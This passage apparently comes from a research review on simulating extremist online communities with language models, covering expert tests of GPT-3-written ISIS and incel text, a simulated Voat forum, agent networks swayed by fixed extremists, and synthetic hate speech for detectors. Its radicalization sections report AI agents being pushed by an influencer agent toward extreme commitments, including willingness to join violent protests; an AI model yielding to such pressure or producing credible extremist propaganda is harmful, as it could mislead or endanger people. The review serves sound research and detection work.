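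Some of the improvement in language has little to do with the particular community. Ghaffari and colleagues tuned a small model on Reddit posts about city life and well-being. When they trained it on all the communities together, its predictions of real comments improved about two-thirds as much as when they told it which community each comment came from. The version trained without community labels also matched the positive or negative tone of real comments about as well as the community-specific versions did. Researchers who compare a tuned model only with a prompted one can therefore mistake general fluency in social-media English for knowledge of an extremist group. Including a model tuned on unrelated forums would let them tell the two apart.

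The same study shows why recognizability is a poor goal. When the team grouped users by the forum they used most, the generated text was easiest to trace to its community but least like real comments overall. Grouping users by the similarity of their writing gave the opposite result. A high score from an origin classifier, such as the one Chu and colleagues used, may therefore partly reflect exaggeration.

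Tuning on posts has no proven advantage for reproducing a community's range of attitudes. The partisan models got the direction of large differences right, but prompting nearly matched them, and the eating-disorder questionnaire has no human answers to compare with. Tuning does seem to help with the related task of recognizing what a community approves of. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. Small tuned models scored 0.64 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best prompted model reached 0.62. However, members can approve of a comment for its wit without sharing the opinion in it.

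The German voting study by Holtdirk and colleagues suggests that when researchers have even a few hundred survey answers from members, training on those is more promising than training on posts. But training on survey answers doesn't guarantee realistic variety. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a large model tuned on answers to an international values survey gave every simulated person the same answer to one question on which real people differed widely. GPT-4o did the same without that tuning.

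None of these studies tested whether tuning helps a model reproduce a community's collective behavior over time or its reaction to an intervention such as a ban. They generated only single posts, replies and answers. The nearest evidence concerns reactions to news, and it comes from prompting alone. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) had two Gemini models comment on pandemic news as members of 207 Reddit communities. Naming the community made the average attitudes of the simulated communities much more realistic. But it did little to help the models predict whether the reaction to an individual story would be positive, negative or mixed. The newer model's accuracy rose from 59% to 63%, and the older one's fell from 63% to 62%. Running the same test with models tuned on each community's earlier posts would show whether tuning teaches a model how a community responds to events or only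 how it usually sounds.

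## Does text that fools experts show that a simulation is faithful?

One demanding test of a model's imitation of a group is to mix its texts with genuine ones and ask specialists to tell them apart. Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) did this with extremist writing in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, and their experts could barely tell the difference. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce how such groups write, at least a paragraph at a time. But a simulation can pass this test with every text and still badly misrepresent the group.

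### The expert survey

The experts were academics who had published peer-reviewed research on the language of incels or the jihadist group ISIS, not just on the groups themselves. One survey used paragraphs from ISIS magazines, and the other used posts from incel forums. According to *AI Extremism* (Baele and Brace, 2024), the fake texts came from a tuned version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

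In two tasks, the experts had to decide whether each text came from the group or from somewhere else. In one task they didn't know that a model had written some of the texts, and in the other the researchers had told them.

The team summarized the results in a guide for CREST, a British center for research on security threats. Without the warning, experts attributed fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of judgments, one percentage point more often than genuine ones. With the warning, they did only slightly better than guessing and had little confidence in their answers. The guide gives no percentages for the incel posts, but the article reports that both kinds of fake text were highly credible. The guide also doesn't give the number of experts, so it's safest to treat the one-point difference as no difference.

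The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks because experts who had no reason to suspect a machine were judging whether a paragraph sounded more like ISIS than like anyone else. A crude parody could pass that test. The guide also leaves out how often the experts attributed other groups' texts to ISIS. If they did so half the time, 87% would mean much less than if they almost never did. The task with the warning is the better test because the experts were looking for fakes.

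Some of the fake texts could also have fooled experts because the model copied them from real ones. The team had used the survey's genuine texts to tune the model, and tuned models sometimes repeat their training text, as the models of Democratic and Republican tweets did. A copied paragraph could fool experts without showing that the model can write a new one. The guide doesn't mention a check for copying.

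The results may not apply to every extremist community, because some groups' language is easier for a model to learn. *IYKYK* (2025) tested how well models identify and define the in-group terms of incels and of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Every model did better on the incel terms, partly because incels build new words from familiar parts. A model might therefore write more convincing incel text than white supremacist text, even if it represented both groups' opinions equally well.

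### How human selection raises the pass rate

The model didn't reliably produce convincing text. The CREST guide describes much of its output as "junk" that nobody would find credible. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's language made small corrections, such as fixing geographical mistakes. Only a small minority was highly credible without correction. The model was usually good at producing insulting labels for outsiders and very short stories, but longer texts needed more correction.

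The guide describes the texts in the surveys as a random sample but doesn't make clear whether the team had removed the junk first. It probably had, since experts would have spotted text that was obviously not credible. That would be reasonable, because the team wanted to know whether propagandists could use such text, and propagandists can also throw away bad drafts. But as a test of simulation, the surveys would then measure the model and its human editors together.

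Selection can raise the pass rate a great deal even if the editor makes mistakes. Let q be the share of the model's texts that would convince an expert, a the share of those convincing texts that the editor keeps, and b the share of unconvincing texts that the editor keeps by mistake. The share of the remaining texts that would convince an expert is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose 20% of the texts are convincing, and the editor keeps 90% of those and 10% of the others. The pass rate rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, although the model hasn't improved. Correcting the texts would raise the pass rate further.

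Selection can also make the set of texts less representative. Suppose that 30% of a model's posts are complaints about women, as on the real forum, and the rest are about work, games and trouble sleeping. An editor might keep 90% of the complaints but only 45% of the other posts, because those don't sound much like incel posts. Complaints would then make up 46% of the set. Each remaining post might be more convincing than the average discarded one, but the set as a whole would exaggerate how often forum members complain about women.

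Pagan and colleagues found a similar trade-off between sounding human and matching what real users meant. In their study, a program selected the text and the users were ordinary people, so the size of the effect may differ when experts select extremist text.

People who run simulations rarely edit the output by hand, because one run can contain thousands of posts. If the simulated members read one another's posts, an unconvincing post can influence the ones that follow. So the relevant pass rate for a simulation is the one for unedited text.

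### A forum of convincing posts with the wrong proportions

An expert who judges one post at a time can't see how often a theme comes up. William Costello, who studies incels, writes in a guest article for the television channel Crime+Investigation that only around 2% of posts on incel forums legitimize violence. On a simulated forum, 20% of posts could do so even if a real member could have written every post there. Experts would find nothing wrong with any single post, but the simulation would overstate support for violence tenfold.

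Even a perfect judge would have trouble noticing this from single posts. Suppose the judge knows the true 2% figure and sees equal numbers of real and simulated posts. The best strategy is to call a post simulated if it legitimizes violence and real if it doesn't. This gets 20% of the simulated posts and 98% of the real ones right, for an overall accuracy of

(0.20 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.59

or 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. An expert who did "only slightly better than guessing" could therefore have been looking at text from a model that exaggerated a theme tenfold. That doesn't mean GPT-3 did so, but the survey couldn't have ruled it out.

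Comparing the two sets as wholes makes the error obvious. A random sample of 100 posts from the real forum would include about 2 that legitimize violence, while a sample of 100 from the simulated forum would include about 20. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

The genuine texts may not represent the group. A magazine contains what ISIS's propagandists chose to publish, which may differ from what its fighters thought or said to one another. Even a perfect imitation would show only that the model can write like the magazine's contributors. Incel forums are closer to ordinary members' speech, but posts can still differ from attitudes. Costello cites a study in which 80% of incels rejected violence completely, which someone who had read only the most violent threads wouldn't expect.

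The expert survey therefore addresses only one of the four criteria that Argyle and colleagues proposed, whether people can tell human and machine text apart. It doesn't address whether ideas and circumstances go together as they do in the real group. Failing the test is also weak evidence against a simulation. An expert could easily have spotted the heart patients simulated in Amirova and colleagues' study by their tone, but the simulated patients might still have been useful to someone who only wanted a list of likely concerns.

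The test is also becoming less useful for telling good simulations from bad ones, because so much machine text now passes. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about news texts, some of them written by one of six models, and couldn't reliably tell which ones a model had written. These readers weren't specialists, though, and news is easier to imitate than a forum full of private slang.

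### Comparing models with what people really wrote

Researchers can compare each generated text with what a particular person actually wrote, instead of relying on a reader's impression. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) did this in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, using a small Llama model and political posts on X from the first half of 2023. The model wrote posts as American and German politicians and replies as ordinary users, with and without tuning. Programs then rated the real and generated texts for qualities such as emotion and hatefulness, and the team measured how strongly the two sets of ratings correlated. A correlation of 1 would mean that the generated texts were hateful exactly when the real ones were.

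Tuning raised the correlation for hatefulness from 0.23 to 0.50 in English replies, but the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.20 in English politicians' posts. The results varied a lot between samples, so the drop may be chance. Even 0.50 is far from a close match, and English replies were the model's best task. The generated German replies resembled the real ones much less on nearly every measure, although the rating programs were also less reliable in German.

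Münker and colleagues recommend measuring a simulation's realism before using it, and using it only in the setting where it was tested. They also want researchers to report the measured error with any finding, to help readers judge how much confidence it deserves. By this standard, a model that passed a test on ISIS magazine paragraphs would need another test before anyone used it to simulate a jihadist chat channel.

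*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, examines whole collections of text. The team gave the model Qwen3 three posts with a user's replies to them, then had it write that user's reply to a fourth post, for 1,000 cases in English and 1,000 in German. They kept every reply, however strange, so human selection couldn't improve the results.

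The researchers describe the individual replies as plausible, though they didn't test this on readers. As a group, the untuned model's replies had more complex sentences, covered a wider range of topics and expressed positive emotions more often than real ones. Some people do write cheerful, well-constructed replies, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to be suspicious and would have to see many to notice that too many were cheerful.

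The team also trained a program to classify single replies as real, tuned or untuned. The table shows the F1 scores of its best version. Random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Source of the reply | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Real user | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tuned model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Untuned model | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Tuning made the model's replies harder to identify, but the program still did much better than chance. The test used a small model and ordinary political arguments, so the scores are weak evidence of how easily a program could identify text from today's best models or from an extremist forum.

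### What a test of the whole corpus would add

A corpus test compares everything the model wrote with a large random sample of what the group wrote, so it can detect differences too small to see in a single text. Suppose an expert correctly labels a post as real or fake only 55% of the time. If the expert judges 400 posts that all come from the same source and goes with the majority of those judgments, the answer will be right about 98% of the time. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the same misleading feature appears in every post.

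A single score for a whole corpus can hide a large error. Münker and colleagues averaged each feature over all the real texts and over all the generated ones, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists of averages. This similarity is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. The untuned English replies scored 0.97 on topics and emotions, even though the researchers could see clear differences in both.

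The imaginary incel forum shows how this can happen. The real forum has 2% of posts that legitimize violence and 98% that don't, and the simulated one has 20% and 80%. The cosine similarity is

(0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.80) / (√(0.02² + 0.98²) × √(0.20² + 0.80²)) ≈ 0.97

So a tenfold exaggeration of the theme that matters most can also score 0.97, because the large category of harmless posts dominates the calculation. A corpus test for an extremist community should report the rate of each important theme separately, especially the rare ones. It should also include a human floor, which here is the difference between two random halves of the real archive.

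Someone has to label the posts before anyone can count them. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) shows how this can work on a large scale. The researchers collected over 6.9 million posts from an incel forum, had two people label 3,028 of them as nonviolent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent, and used those labels to adjust and evaluate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as coders. A comparison has to use the same definition for both sets of posts. A count that includes implicitly violent language will usually be higher than a count of posts that legitimize violence, so Costello's 2% would be the wrong benchmark for it.

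Using a model to label the posts could introduce errors. If real members express threats in slang that the labeling model misses, while simulated members express them in plain English, the simulation will look too violent by comparison. People should check a sample of the labels from both the real and the simulated posts.

The test should also record who wrote what. If 20 posts in 1,000 legitimize violence, they might come from 20 members who each wrote one, or from one member who wrote all 20. A simulation could match the total but distribute the posts wrongly among members, for example because all its members share one description and are equally likely to produce such a post. A moderator would respond very differently in the two cases, since banning one person would solve the problem only if that person wrote all 20 posts.

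## Can simulated users reproduce how a fringe forum behaves or how people radicalize?

Researchers let many simulated users interact to study how members affect one another, for example whether quarrels get worse or a few loud people change everyone else's mind. Comparing generated posts with an archive can't show this. The most carefully checked simulation of a forum on a fringe platform got the forum's size and activity about right but not where hostility occurred. In simulations of radicalization, models give more extreme answers under pressure, but nobody has compared those changes with changes in real people.

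### How a simulated forum runs

Simulated users, which researchers usually call agents, are often copies of one language model with different personas. The model chooses actions and writes text, while an ordinary program tracks time, stores the posts and selects which ones each agent sees. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a Reddit-like forum this way.

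1. *Personas.* The program gives each user an age, an education, a political leaning, a few interests and a tendency to be more or less toxic.
2. *Activation.* In each round, which represents an hour, the program activates some users and allows each of them between one and ten actions. Most get very few.
3. *Feed.* Each active user sees recent posts, starting with those that have the most likes and dislikes.
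4. *Choice.* The model picks from a menu of three options. One is always to do nothing, and the program draws the other two at random from posting, commenting, reading, searching and sharing a link.
5. *Text.* If the action involves writing, the model writes a post or reply that fits the persona. For a reply, it sees no more than the last three items in the thread.
6. *Repetition.* The program saves the new text, which other users may see in later rounds. At the end of each day it removes some inactive users and adds new ones.

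In the team's example, a simulated user becomes active at 10 a.m., replies to anyone who has mentioned it, shares an article about grid batteries and reads a thread. At 5 p.m. it comments on a post and then does nothing. It has no memory of the morning, but the program keeps a record of its interests and updates them after it comments.

Simulations of opinion change must also update each user's opinion. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the model a post, along with the user's current opinion and stubbornness. The model picks the user's new opinion from 11 labels, and the program converts that label to a number between −1 and 1.

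### Thirty simulated months on Voat

Voat, now closed, was a Reddit-like site with an alt-right lean. Tomašević and colleagues simulated its technology forum using a model without the usual safeguards, so that the simulated users could quarrel. They ran the 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. This is an unusually thorough check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed earlier simulations and found that many researchers had only judged whether the results seemed believable.

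| Average over 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Users active per day | 37 | 33 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The first three rows match because the 99% confidence intervals for the simulation and the real forum overlap. This is a loose test, because the real forum varied so much that its interval for the number of users runs from 505 to 677. The team had also set the simulation's growth, turnover and activity rates using ten other periods from the same forum. The language model therefore had little effect on the number of users, and a realistic number is mostly evidence that these settings were sensible.

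The toxicity score is a program's estimate of how likely a text is to be toxic. Simulated opening posts averaged 0.116, nearly four times the 0.031 of real ones, while simulated comments averaged 0.161, about 15% less than real comments. On Voat the hostility was mostly in the replies, but the simulated users were often hostile from the first post. The two errors partly cancel out in the overall average, which therefore understates how badly the simulation misplaced the hostility. Someone who used the simulation to test a moderation rule could greatly overestimate how much abuse screening opening posts would remove.

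Simulated threads also didn't become more toxic as they went on, once the team adjusted for the difference between posts and comments. This is unsurprising because the simulated users had no memory, so they couldn't carry hostility over from earlier exchanges. The toxicity came largely from the personas. In a shorter 10-day version, neutral personas reduced average toxicity by 47%. Tomašević and colleagues say they prompted the toxicity and don't claim that it emerged from the platform.

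The simulation also spread activity too evenly. In a typical period on Voat, the most prolific 1% of users wrote about 30% of the opening posts, compared with 5% in the simulation. The well-connected users at the center of the network made up 5% of its largest connected part on Voat but 20% in the simulation. Pairs of simulated users were less likely to interact more than once. For a fringe community that depends on a few committed members, the simulation would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of banning them.

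The simulated users stayed almost entirely within Voat's range of subjects. A program sorted each run's threads into about 24 topics, and 99.6% of these resembled at least one of 140 topics from Voat. The comparison did not measure how much of Voat's range the simulated users covered. The team had also chosen the users' interests from a list of technology topics and supplied 1,000 links from the real forum, so a large difference in subjects would have been surprising.

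These results don't show that a model can simulate an extremist community. Although Voat attracted people with fringe views, this forum covered topics such as privacy, electric cars and Linux. The team gave each persona one of four right-of-center political types from a Pew typology, in proportions they chose by judgment, and drew traits such as age and education from broad ranges instead of from data on the forum's users. The forum was also an easy case for simulated users without memory, because the average post received only about one comment. Tomašević and colleagues expect the same errors to be worse in larger communities.

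Whether such errors are acceptable depends on what the simulation is for. Larooij and Törnberg cite the simulation expert Robert Sargent, who defines operational validity as being accurate enough for the intended purpose and setting. By this standard, the Voat simulation might be good enough for testing software that has to handle a realistic number of posts, but it isn't accurate enough to predict which members or threads will cause trouble.

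### Five extremists among 104 simulated people

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how a few people with fixed views affect everyone else. They placed five extremists at random in a network of 104 simulated people, each connected to about six others. In one scenario, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to take six election-related actions, such as voting or sharing an unverified claim of fraud. The extremists' message then spread through the network, and the others answered again. This continued for up to five rounds, with a diary reminding them of earlier rounds.

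"Extremist" here means someone who always gives the most extreme answer. In the election scenario, the extremists fanatically support an outsider candidate and reject all mainstream political institutions. Their prompt doesn't mention violence.

The table shows how many points the average answer moved toward the extremists' position.

| Model | Everyone | Without the extremists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.89 | 2.83 |
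| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The first column includes the extremists' own answers, which raise the average even if nobody else changes their mind. If ρ is the extremists' share of the population, then

total shift = (1 − ρ) × (shift among the others) + ρ × (extremists' distance from the starting average)

Extremists are 5 of the 104 people, so ρ is 0.048. On a seven-point scale nobody can be more than 6 points from the average, so the extremists' answers can add at most 0.048 × 6 ≈ 0.29 points. They added 0.20, so with the first three models more than nine-tenths of the shift came from the 99 other people.

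The extremists' prompt lists an answer to each question and labels these answers "FIXED", so their steadfastness isn't a finding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees one-sided influence. The others gave in very easily, which the prompt didn't dictate. In a scenario about an epidemic, average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to 2.3, and nearly all of the overall change in opinion happened in the first round.

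One likely reason is that the simulated ordinary people had few views to defend, whereas real voters usually have some loyalties before a campaigner reaches them. The example persona in the paper describes a 33-year-old woman's income, empathy and sense of duty, but gives her no party or political opinions. Her income is in Chinese yuan, although the questions concern an election to Congress.

The number of extremists also made almost no difference. In a scenario about a financial crisis, a single extremist moved the others by 2.79 points, five moved them by 2.80 and ten by 2.76. If the extremists were persuading the others gradually, more of them should have had more effect. The result may be partly due to the rule for spreading the message, which lets everyone who receives it pass it on from then on. One alarming message may also have been enough to indicate to the model what kind of story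 to continue.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because the study lacks a control. Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before anyone interacted, but they didn't run the opinion scenarios for the same number of rounds without extremists. Some of the 104 people might have become more alarmed anyway as they thought about a banking crisis. A second useful control would replace the extremists with five equally loud moderates. If the moderates moved opinion just as far, the result would reflect a model's tendency to follow any forceful message.

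A fourth scenario, the prisoner's dilemma, did include a run without extremists. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each scores higher by refusing, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both refuse than if both cooperate. With GPT-5.5, five players who always refused reduced cooperation from 95% to 83% of all choices. Their own refusals account for almost 5 of those 12 percentage points. Some of the rest came from players who stopped cooperating with someone who had already refused to cooperate with them, which is a reasonable response and little evidence of extremism.

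Claude's simulated people moved 2.53 points in the first round, almost as far as the other models', but most then moved back, so its smaller shift isn't simply resistance. The team found no refusals or disclaimers that would explain this. If the experiment had stopped after one round, all four models would have looked much the same. There is no human experiment to show which model behaves most like people.

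### Simulated radicalization in conversation

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied simulated radicalization one person at a time. Simulated radicalization occurs when a model playing a person shifts toward extreme answers. It differs from synthetic radicalization, in which machine-made content or characters radicalize real people. They built 3,309 personas, each based on one participant in a 2024 US survey. For each persona, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, played the person and another played an influencer.

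1. *Finding beliefs.* The influencer chatted with the person until it had identified an important belief. The person also chose the least important belief from a list of ten, such as "Violets are more appealing than roses."
2. *Conversation.* For 30 turns, the influencer tried to make one of the two beliefs more extreme. In control conversations, it discussed the same belief neutrally.
3. *Questionnaire.* Every five turns, the person answered questions that didn't become part of the conversation.

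The questionnaire had six measures:

- how important the belief was
- how much more warmly the person felt toward its supporters than its opponents
- how much money a month the person would give to support it
- how many hours a week the person would spend on it
- willingness to join a protest for it that might turn violent
- willingness to go to war for it

All six rose compared with the control conversations, and they rose more when the influencer reinforced an important belief than when it promoted an unimportant one. The team measured this advantage as

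Δ = (Rᵤ − R꜀) − (Pᵤ − P꜀)

where R is the score for the important belief, P is the score for the unimportant one, and the subscripts u and c stand for the influencer's conversation and the neutral control. Suppose pressure raises the importance of the first belief by 1 point more than the neutral chat does, and that of the second by 0.4. Then Δ is 0.6.

A positive Δ fits the idea that people are easier to push further in a direction they already favor. But the two beliefs differed in more than importance, since one was a view about life that came up in conversation and the other was a trivial preference from a list. Seckin and colleagues also report that Δ was above zero from the start of the interaction, and attribute this to the person's existing preference for the important belief. That can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the control for the same belief should remove that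 preference.

Four of the measures have a further problem because they cover the same things as the influencer's instructions. Those instructions were to care a great deal about the belief, feel 100 degrees of warmth toward supporters and none toward opponents, spend 80 hours a week on the belief and give $10,000 a month. The other model was then asked for its own figures, and it could have copied any hours or donations the influencer mentioned. The questions about violence are more informative because the instructions didn't mention protest or war. When the influencer promoted an unimportant belief, the other model's willingness to join a violent protest fell at first, as it did in the control, and was slightly higher than in the control only after about ten turns.

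To check that the model wasn't just agreeing with everything, the team asked about a third belief related to the important one. Scores for the related belief also rose, while those for the unimportant belief stayed low. The team interprets this as a sign that the model's beliefs are connected, as those people's are. But some of the pairs are so similar that the test is weak. One person's important belief was that time outdoors improves well-being, and the related belief was that fresh air and hard work clear the mind and body. A model that had only learned to agree with the first would probably agree with the second.

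The example beliefs are also mostly harmless, such as that retirement improves quality of life or that people present an idealized version of themselves online. Hardly anyone would go to war over them, so a model that becomes more willing to may have learned that the conversation calls for enthusiasm, without going through anything like the process by which a person joins a violent group. The wording of the question about war also affected the results. By the end of the conversations, 6% to 8% of answers included a statement that the speaker was an AI, but removing them didn't change the overall pattern. A second small model, Qwen3 8B, gave similar results.

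Seckin and colleagues say their study examines the weaknesses of AI systems and isn't meant to show how vulnerable people are. It is useful for that purpose, since companies increasingly let AI systems act for their users. But there is no human comparison for judging how well it simulates radicalization, and trying to radicalize volunteers to get one would be unethical. The team adds that people would remember the questionnaires, which could change the rest of the conversation. A harmless version could avoid both problems by trying to increase volunteers' enthusiasm for time outdoors and questioning separate groups after five, ten or thirty turns. If enthusiasm scores rose much faster for the model than for the volunteers, there would be little reason to trust the model to simulate how people come to support violence.

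### When a simulation returns its own assumptions

These experiments share a problem called circularity, in which a simulation produces a result that the researcher already wrote into it. Larooij and Törnberg point out that critics made the same complaint about older simulations, whose simulated people followed simple rules that often reflected the modeler's intuitions. Those rules were visible, but with a language model, an assumption can come from one adjective in a persona or from billions of words of training text, and nobody can fully trace its effect.

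Michailidis and colleagues gave their partisan personas a questionnaire and also placed up to 500 of them on a simulated platform resembling Twitter, where they could share posts and follow one another. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. After the team removed the explicitly partisan statements from the personas, connections between the parties became almost as common as in real political networks on Twitter. The platform's rules were the same both times, so a researcher who had tried only the full personas could easily have blamed the platform for a division that came from the prompts.

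Leaving strong views out of the prompts doesn't solve the problem, because models have tendencies of their own. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes work by Chuang and colleagues in which networks of simulated people drifted toward consensus unless the researchers gave them confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) based its simulated users on real people in heated debates and still found that they moved toward neutral positions. Simulated members of an extremist community may therefore become moderate for reasons that don't apply to real members. If researchers add confirmation bias to prevent this, the members' continued extremism isn't evidence about real communities, because it may only reflect the added bias.

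Comparing two runs that differ in only one respect reduces circularity but doesn't remove it. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues wrote each simulated person's stubbornness into the prompts, then ran the same simulation with and without a platform recommending new contacts or posts from strangers. Average polarization, measured as the variance of opinions, was higher with recommendations, though by no more than 0.12 in the main experiments. The prompts didn't specify that difference, but it could still depend on how stubborn the simulated people were.

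*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that simulations of past events can also get their results from the training data. For instance, if researchers simulated the ban of a well-known extremist forum, the simulated members might move to the same alternative site as the real ones because the training data described the move.

A circular simulation can still help work out what an assumption implies. Larooij and Törnberg explain that this kind of model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an outcome, but not that it is necessary, because other mechanisms might produce the same outcome. The fixed-extremist study shows that a few stubborn people can shift a population whose members are as easily led as these models, though it doesn't show that real populations are so easily led.

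### Robustness audits and the case for simulation

Researchers can detect some of these problems by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the result still holds. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) call for such tests in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* before anyone bases a scientific claim on a simulation. In their first example, two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both were told in a persona that they were strategic and wanted the highest payoff. The only change was whether the prompt presented this persona as a paragraph or as bullet points.

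| Model | Largest difference in cooperation between persona formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

With GPT-5.2, the players who read bullet points cooperated much less often. A researcher who used DeepSeek-V3.2 would have seen no problem. Repeating a simulation with one other model, as Seckin and colleagues did, therefore helps but doesn't establish that a result is general.

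It is also hard to guess which details of a simulation will matter. In a second simulation, Ye and colleagues had 100 simulated people with fixed opinions on AI regulation interact on a social network. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five slightly increased the share of interactions between like-minded people, from 54% to 57%. Changing how much they remembered had no clear effect. But *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also simulated an echo chamber and found that a simpler kind of memory cut one measure of it from 0.41 to 0.19. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a small Qwen model turned the same measure slightly negative.

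A simulation's result can change for legitimate reasons, so Ye and colleagues separate changes to the social situation from changes to how the prompt presents it. If an echo chamber forms only when people start out with like-minded friends, researchers learn where their claim applies, whereas one that forms only when the personas are in bullet points is a product of the software. Ye and colleagues want a few checks from researchers looking for ideas, more from those explaining why polarization happens, and the most from those advising a government or platform. This partly answers the objection that full audits cost too much. They add that researchers should report what they left untested.

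Passing an audit doesn't make a simulation accurate. A model that always makes jihadists talk like characters in a news report would pass any number of formatting tests. Ye and colleagues accept this and describe robustness as a test of whether a finding is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality. The Voat team did some of both. Besides comparing their simulation with reality, they varied its settings in ten ways and found that toxicity depended mostly on the personas.

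Defenders of these methods think critics give up too early. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that five challenges facing them are solvable and that future models should help. Simulated users that use language also have an advantage over older, purely numerical ones. In the numerical models that Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tested, a calm message and an aggressive one have the same effect if they express the same opinion, while their language-model users respond to the difference. *Agent-based Modeling* cites a study in which language-model users followed observed polarization more closely than two standard mathematical models did. This is a good reason to keep working on such simulations of radicalization, where what people say to one another is so important.

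Better models alone probably won't solve the problem. GPT-5.5 shifted toward the fixed extremists almost as completely as the other two models that shifted most. Circularity comes from the design of the experiment, and a more capable model may follow a badly designed prompt even more faithfully. Tomašević and colleagues believe they could tune away the errors in toxicity, and they may be right, but a simulation with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any data. A tuned version would need to pass a test on a forum that wasn't used for tuning.

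The strongest test is to make the same change in the simulation and among people, then compare the effects. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) does this for changes to a social media feed, using a field experiment with human participants, and the same approach could work for some moderation rules. Researchers could not ethically run such an experiment on radicalization. The nearest substitute would be to compare the simulation's predictions with an extremist forum's posts from before and after a real event, such as a leader's arrest, that happened after the model's training data ended. Researchers would have to publish the predictions before looking at the members' reactions.

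## Do simulated extremists help moderation and counter-extremism work?

The best evidence that simulated extremists help comes from training detectors, programs that flag hateful or extremist posts. A detector can learn from simulated posts even if they misrepresent the group. A simulation used to test moderation rules or train staff, however, has to react as real people would, and no published study seems to have shown that a simulated extremist does.

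### Synthetic hate speech for detectors

Collections of real hate speech cover some targets much better than others. In HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, the three most common target groups account for 44% of the labeled examples and the ten least common for under 3%. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated speakers to fill such gaps.

1. *Personas.* GPT-4o read hateful posts from /pol/, the politics board of the website 4chan, and described the likely writer of each. After removing near-duplicates, the team had about 257,000 hateful personas, and it added 200,000 ordinary ones from an existing collection.
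2. *Selection.* A program picked 2,285 personas that differed from one another as much as possible.
3. *Writing.* Eight models wrote short monologues giving each persona's positive or negative views of 34 groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and women. This produced 791,000 usable texts.
4. *Labeling.* Six automated judges voted on whether each text was hate speech, and four votes were enough. About 14% of the texts qualified.
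5. *Balancing.* The final training set had 67,452 texts, half of them hateful, with similar numbers for each target group.

The team then trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on these texts alone and tested it on four outside datasets. Its F1 score averaged 77.5 out of 100, compared with 73.6 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 81.1 for the best large model that the team prompted, rather than trained, to spot hate speech. Synthetic text can therefore train a usable detector without any human-written examples.

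However, one of the four outside datasets is itself machine-written, and the detector scored highest on it, at 88.9. The detector averaged 73.7 on the three human-written datasets. Cardiff-RoBERTa, a detector trained on 13 earlier hate-speech datasets, averaged 77.1 on the same three, though its training data may have overlapped with them.

Zhang and colleagues gave several existing detectors further training on the synthetic texts and report that the average score of each improved. These results also look different when split in the same way, so the table separates the machine-written dataset from the average of the three human-written ones.

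| Detector | Machine-written text, before and after | Human-written text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

The first four were already hate-speech or toxicity detectors, and most of their improvement was on machine-written text. The two strongest didn't improve at all on human posts. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, improved by almost 8 points on both kinds of text. Synthetic hate speech seems to help a model new to the task but add little to one already trained on human posts. It may still be useful if platforms expect more machine-written hate speech.

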